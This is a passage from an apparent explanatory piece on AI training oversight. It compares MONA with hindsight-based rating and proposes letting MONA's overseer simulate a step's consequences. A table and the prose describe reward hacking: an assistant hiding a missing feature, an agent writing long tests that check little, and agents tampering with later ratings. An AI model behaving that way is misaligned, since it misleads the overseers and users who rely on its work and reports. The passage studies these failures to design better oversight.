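|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant hides a missing feature | Looks good | Looks bad | Depends on whether the customer complains |
| Agent writes undemanding tests | Looks bad to a careful overseer | Looks bad only if the simulation shows the program in use | Looks good |

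They conflict if a trainer applies hindsight to an agent's whole sequence of steps and credits the early steps with the final rating. An agent able to corrupt that rating would again gain by preparing to do so, which is the incentive MONA removes. MONA does not solve the problem Liang and colleagues describe, in which an agent can win approval for a single step by making it look better than it is, for instance by writing long tests that check very little.

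A trainer could combine them by letting MONA's overseer simulate the consequences of a step before approving it. The real result would still not affect the reward for that step, so the agent could not gain by tampering with the result later. The overseer could also judge the step on better evidence than the agent's own description. But the simulation would have to show whether the program works for the people who use it. If it showed only whether the program passed the agent's tests, the overseer would approve the same trick in advance.
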